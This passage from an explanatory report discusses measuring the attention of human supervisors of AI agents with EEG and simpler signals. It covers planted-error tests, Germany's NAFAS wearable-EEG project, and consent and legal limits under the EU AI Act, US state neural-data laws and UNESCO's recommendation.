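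Simpler measures can provide much of the same information. Someone who approves a long plan after two seconds has not read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times stay flat as the work gets more complex and whether people object less often as they tire. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the supervisor catches them. This measures error detection directly, but it takes many planted errors to get a precise estimate. A supervisor who catches seven out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A brain signal could in principle provide information between planted errors, and the planted errors could be used to test whether the signal predicts what the supervisor catches.

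### Wearable EEG and NAFAS

None of these uses is practical if the equipment takes too long to fit. The MIT sessions lasted about an hour and a half, including fitting a cap with 48 electrodes. Consumer headsets are quicker to put on, but Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) caution that they give only rough estimates of states such as stress and focus, and that muscle movements easily disrupt their readings.

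Germany is funding a large attempt to close this gap, a four-year project called Neuroadaptivity for Autonomous Systems (NAFAS). The Cyberagentur, a state agency that funds security research, is providing about 30 million euros. The project is run by Zander Labs, the company of Thorsten Zander, who led the Berlin cursor experiment. According to Cyberagentur's *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI)*, the project aims to create machines that adapt in real time to the user's "cognitive and affective states".

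The most concrete published results concern hardware. Fraunhofer IDMT's *Mobile EEG for neuroadaptive systems* (2026) describes electrode patches worn on the face, which the institute refined for the project and extended with electrodes on top of the head, where the brain's response to errors is strongest. The MIT decoder used only nine electrodes, all from that area. In January 2026, Zander Labs presented an integrated system that detects mental workload and adapts a user interface to it.

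Fraunhofer IDMT calls the patches quick and easy to apply, but its announcement gives no setup time or accuracy figures. The demonstrators are for research use only, and the project is due to end in November 2027. So far, it has shown that a wearable system for measuring workload can be built, which is relevant to checking a supervisor's attention. A convincing test for supervision would compare how many agent errors supervisors miss with and without the system.

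### Consent and the law

An employer who wants supervisors to wear EEG needs more than their signed consent, because workers who fear losing their jobs cannot refuse freely. For this reason, European data protection authorities are sceptical of consent given to an employer. Workers also can't easily know what they are agreeing to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that people cannot see how a system interprets their brain signals, and a recording made to detect errors might later reveal drowsiness or stress. Mitchell and colleagues call even their own simpler measures, such as review times, a form of workplace surveillance, and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate workers' performance.

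The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it may also restrict the use of brain signals to support that oversight. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. EEG measures the body, so it probably counts as biometric data when it can be linked to a person. Whether a decoder infers an emotion depends on what it is built to detect. The Act's preamble counts surprise, disgust and satisfaction as emotions, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue.

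A fatigue warning should therefore fall outside the ban, while a decoder of satisfaction with an agent's answers would probably fall within it. An error detector is less clear-cut. Its developer could argue that noticing a mistake is a judgement, not an emotion, but the brain's response to a mistake is hard to separate from surprise. The safety exception may cover someone supervising a robot that could injure people, but is much less likely to cover someone reviewing an agent's spreadsheets, because the European Commission's guidelines limit it to protecting life and health. A camera that reads supervisors' faces raises the same questions.

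In the United States, legal protection for neural data depends on the state. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California's law protects people in their role as employees, but Colorado's generally does not. California's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so a judgement read from a worker's face would not count as neural data, even if it matched one read from EEG.

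UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity at work and calls for explicit consent and transparency. Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that data protection law is enough, because it mainly governs who may see the data rather than systems that use brain signals to steer people. They propose that systems interpreting brain signals should owe their users loyalty, care and confidentiality, as doctors and lawyers do.

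Some of the privacy risk depends on where the signal goes. A warning that the supervisor's attention is slipping could stay on their own device, which would suggest a break and then delete the recording. A stop signal only needs to send one command to the machine. Flags for review are harder to keep private because a second person has to see them, and that person can also tell from them when the supervisor did not react.
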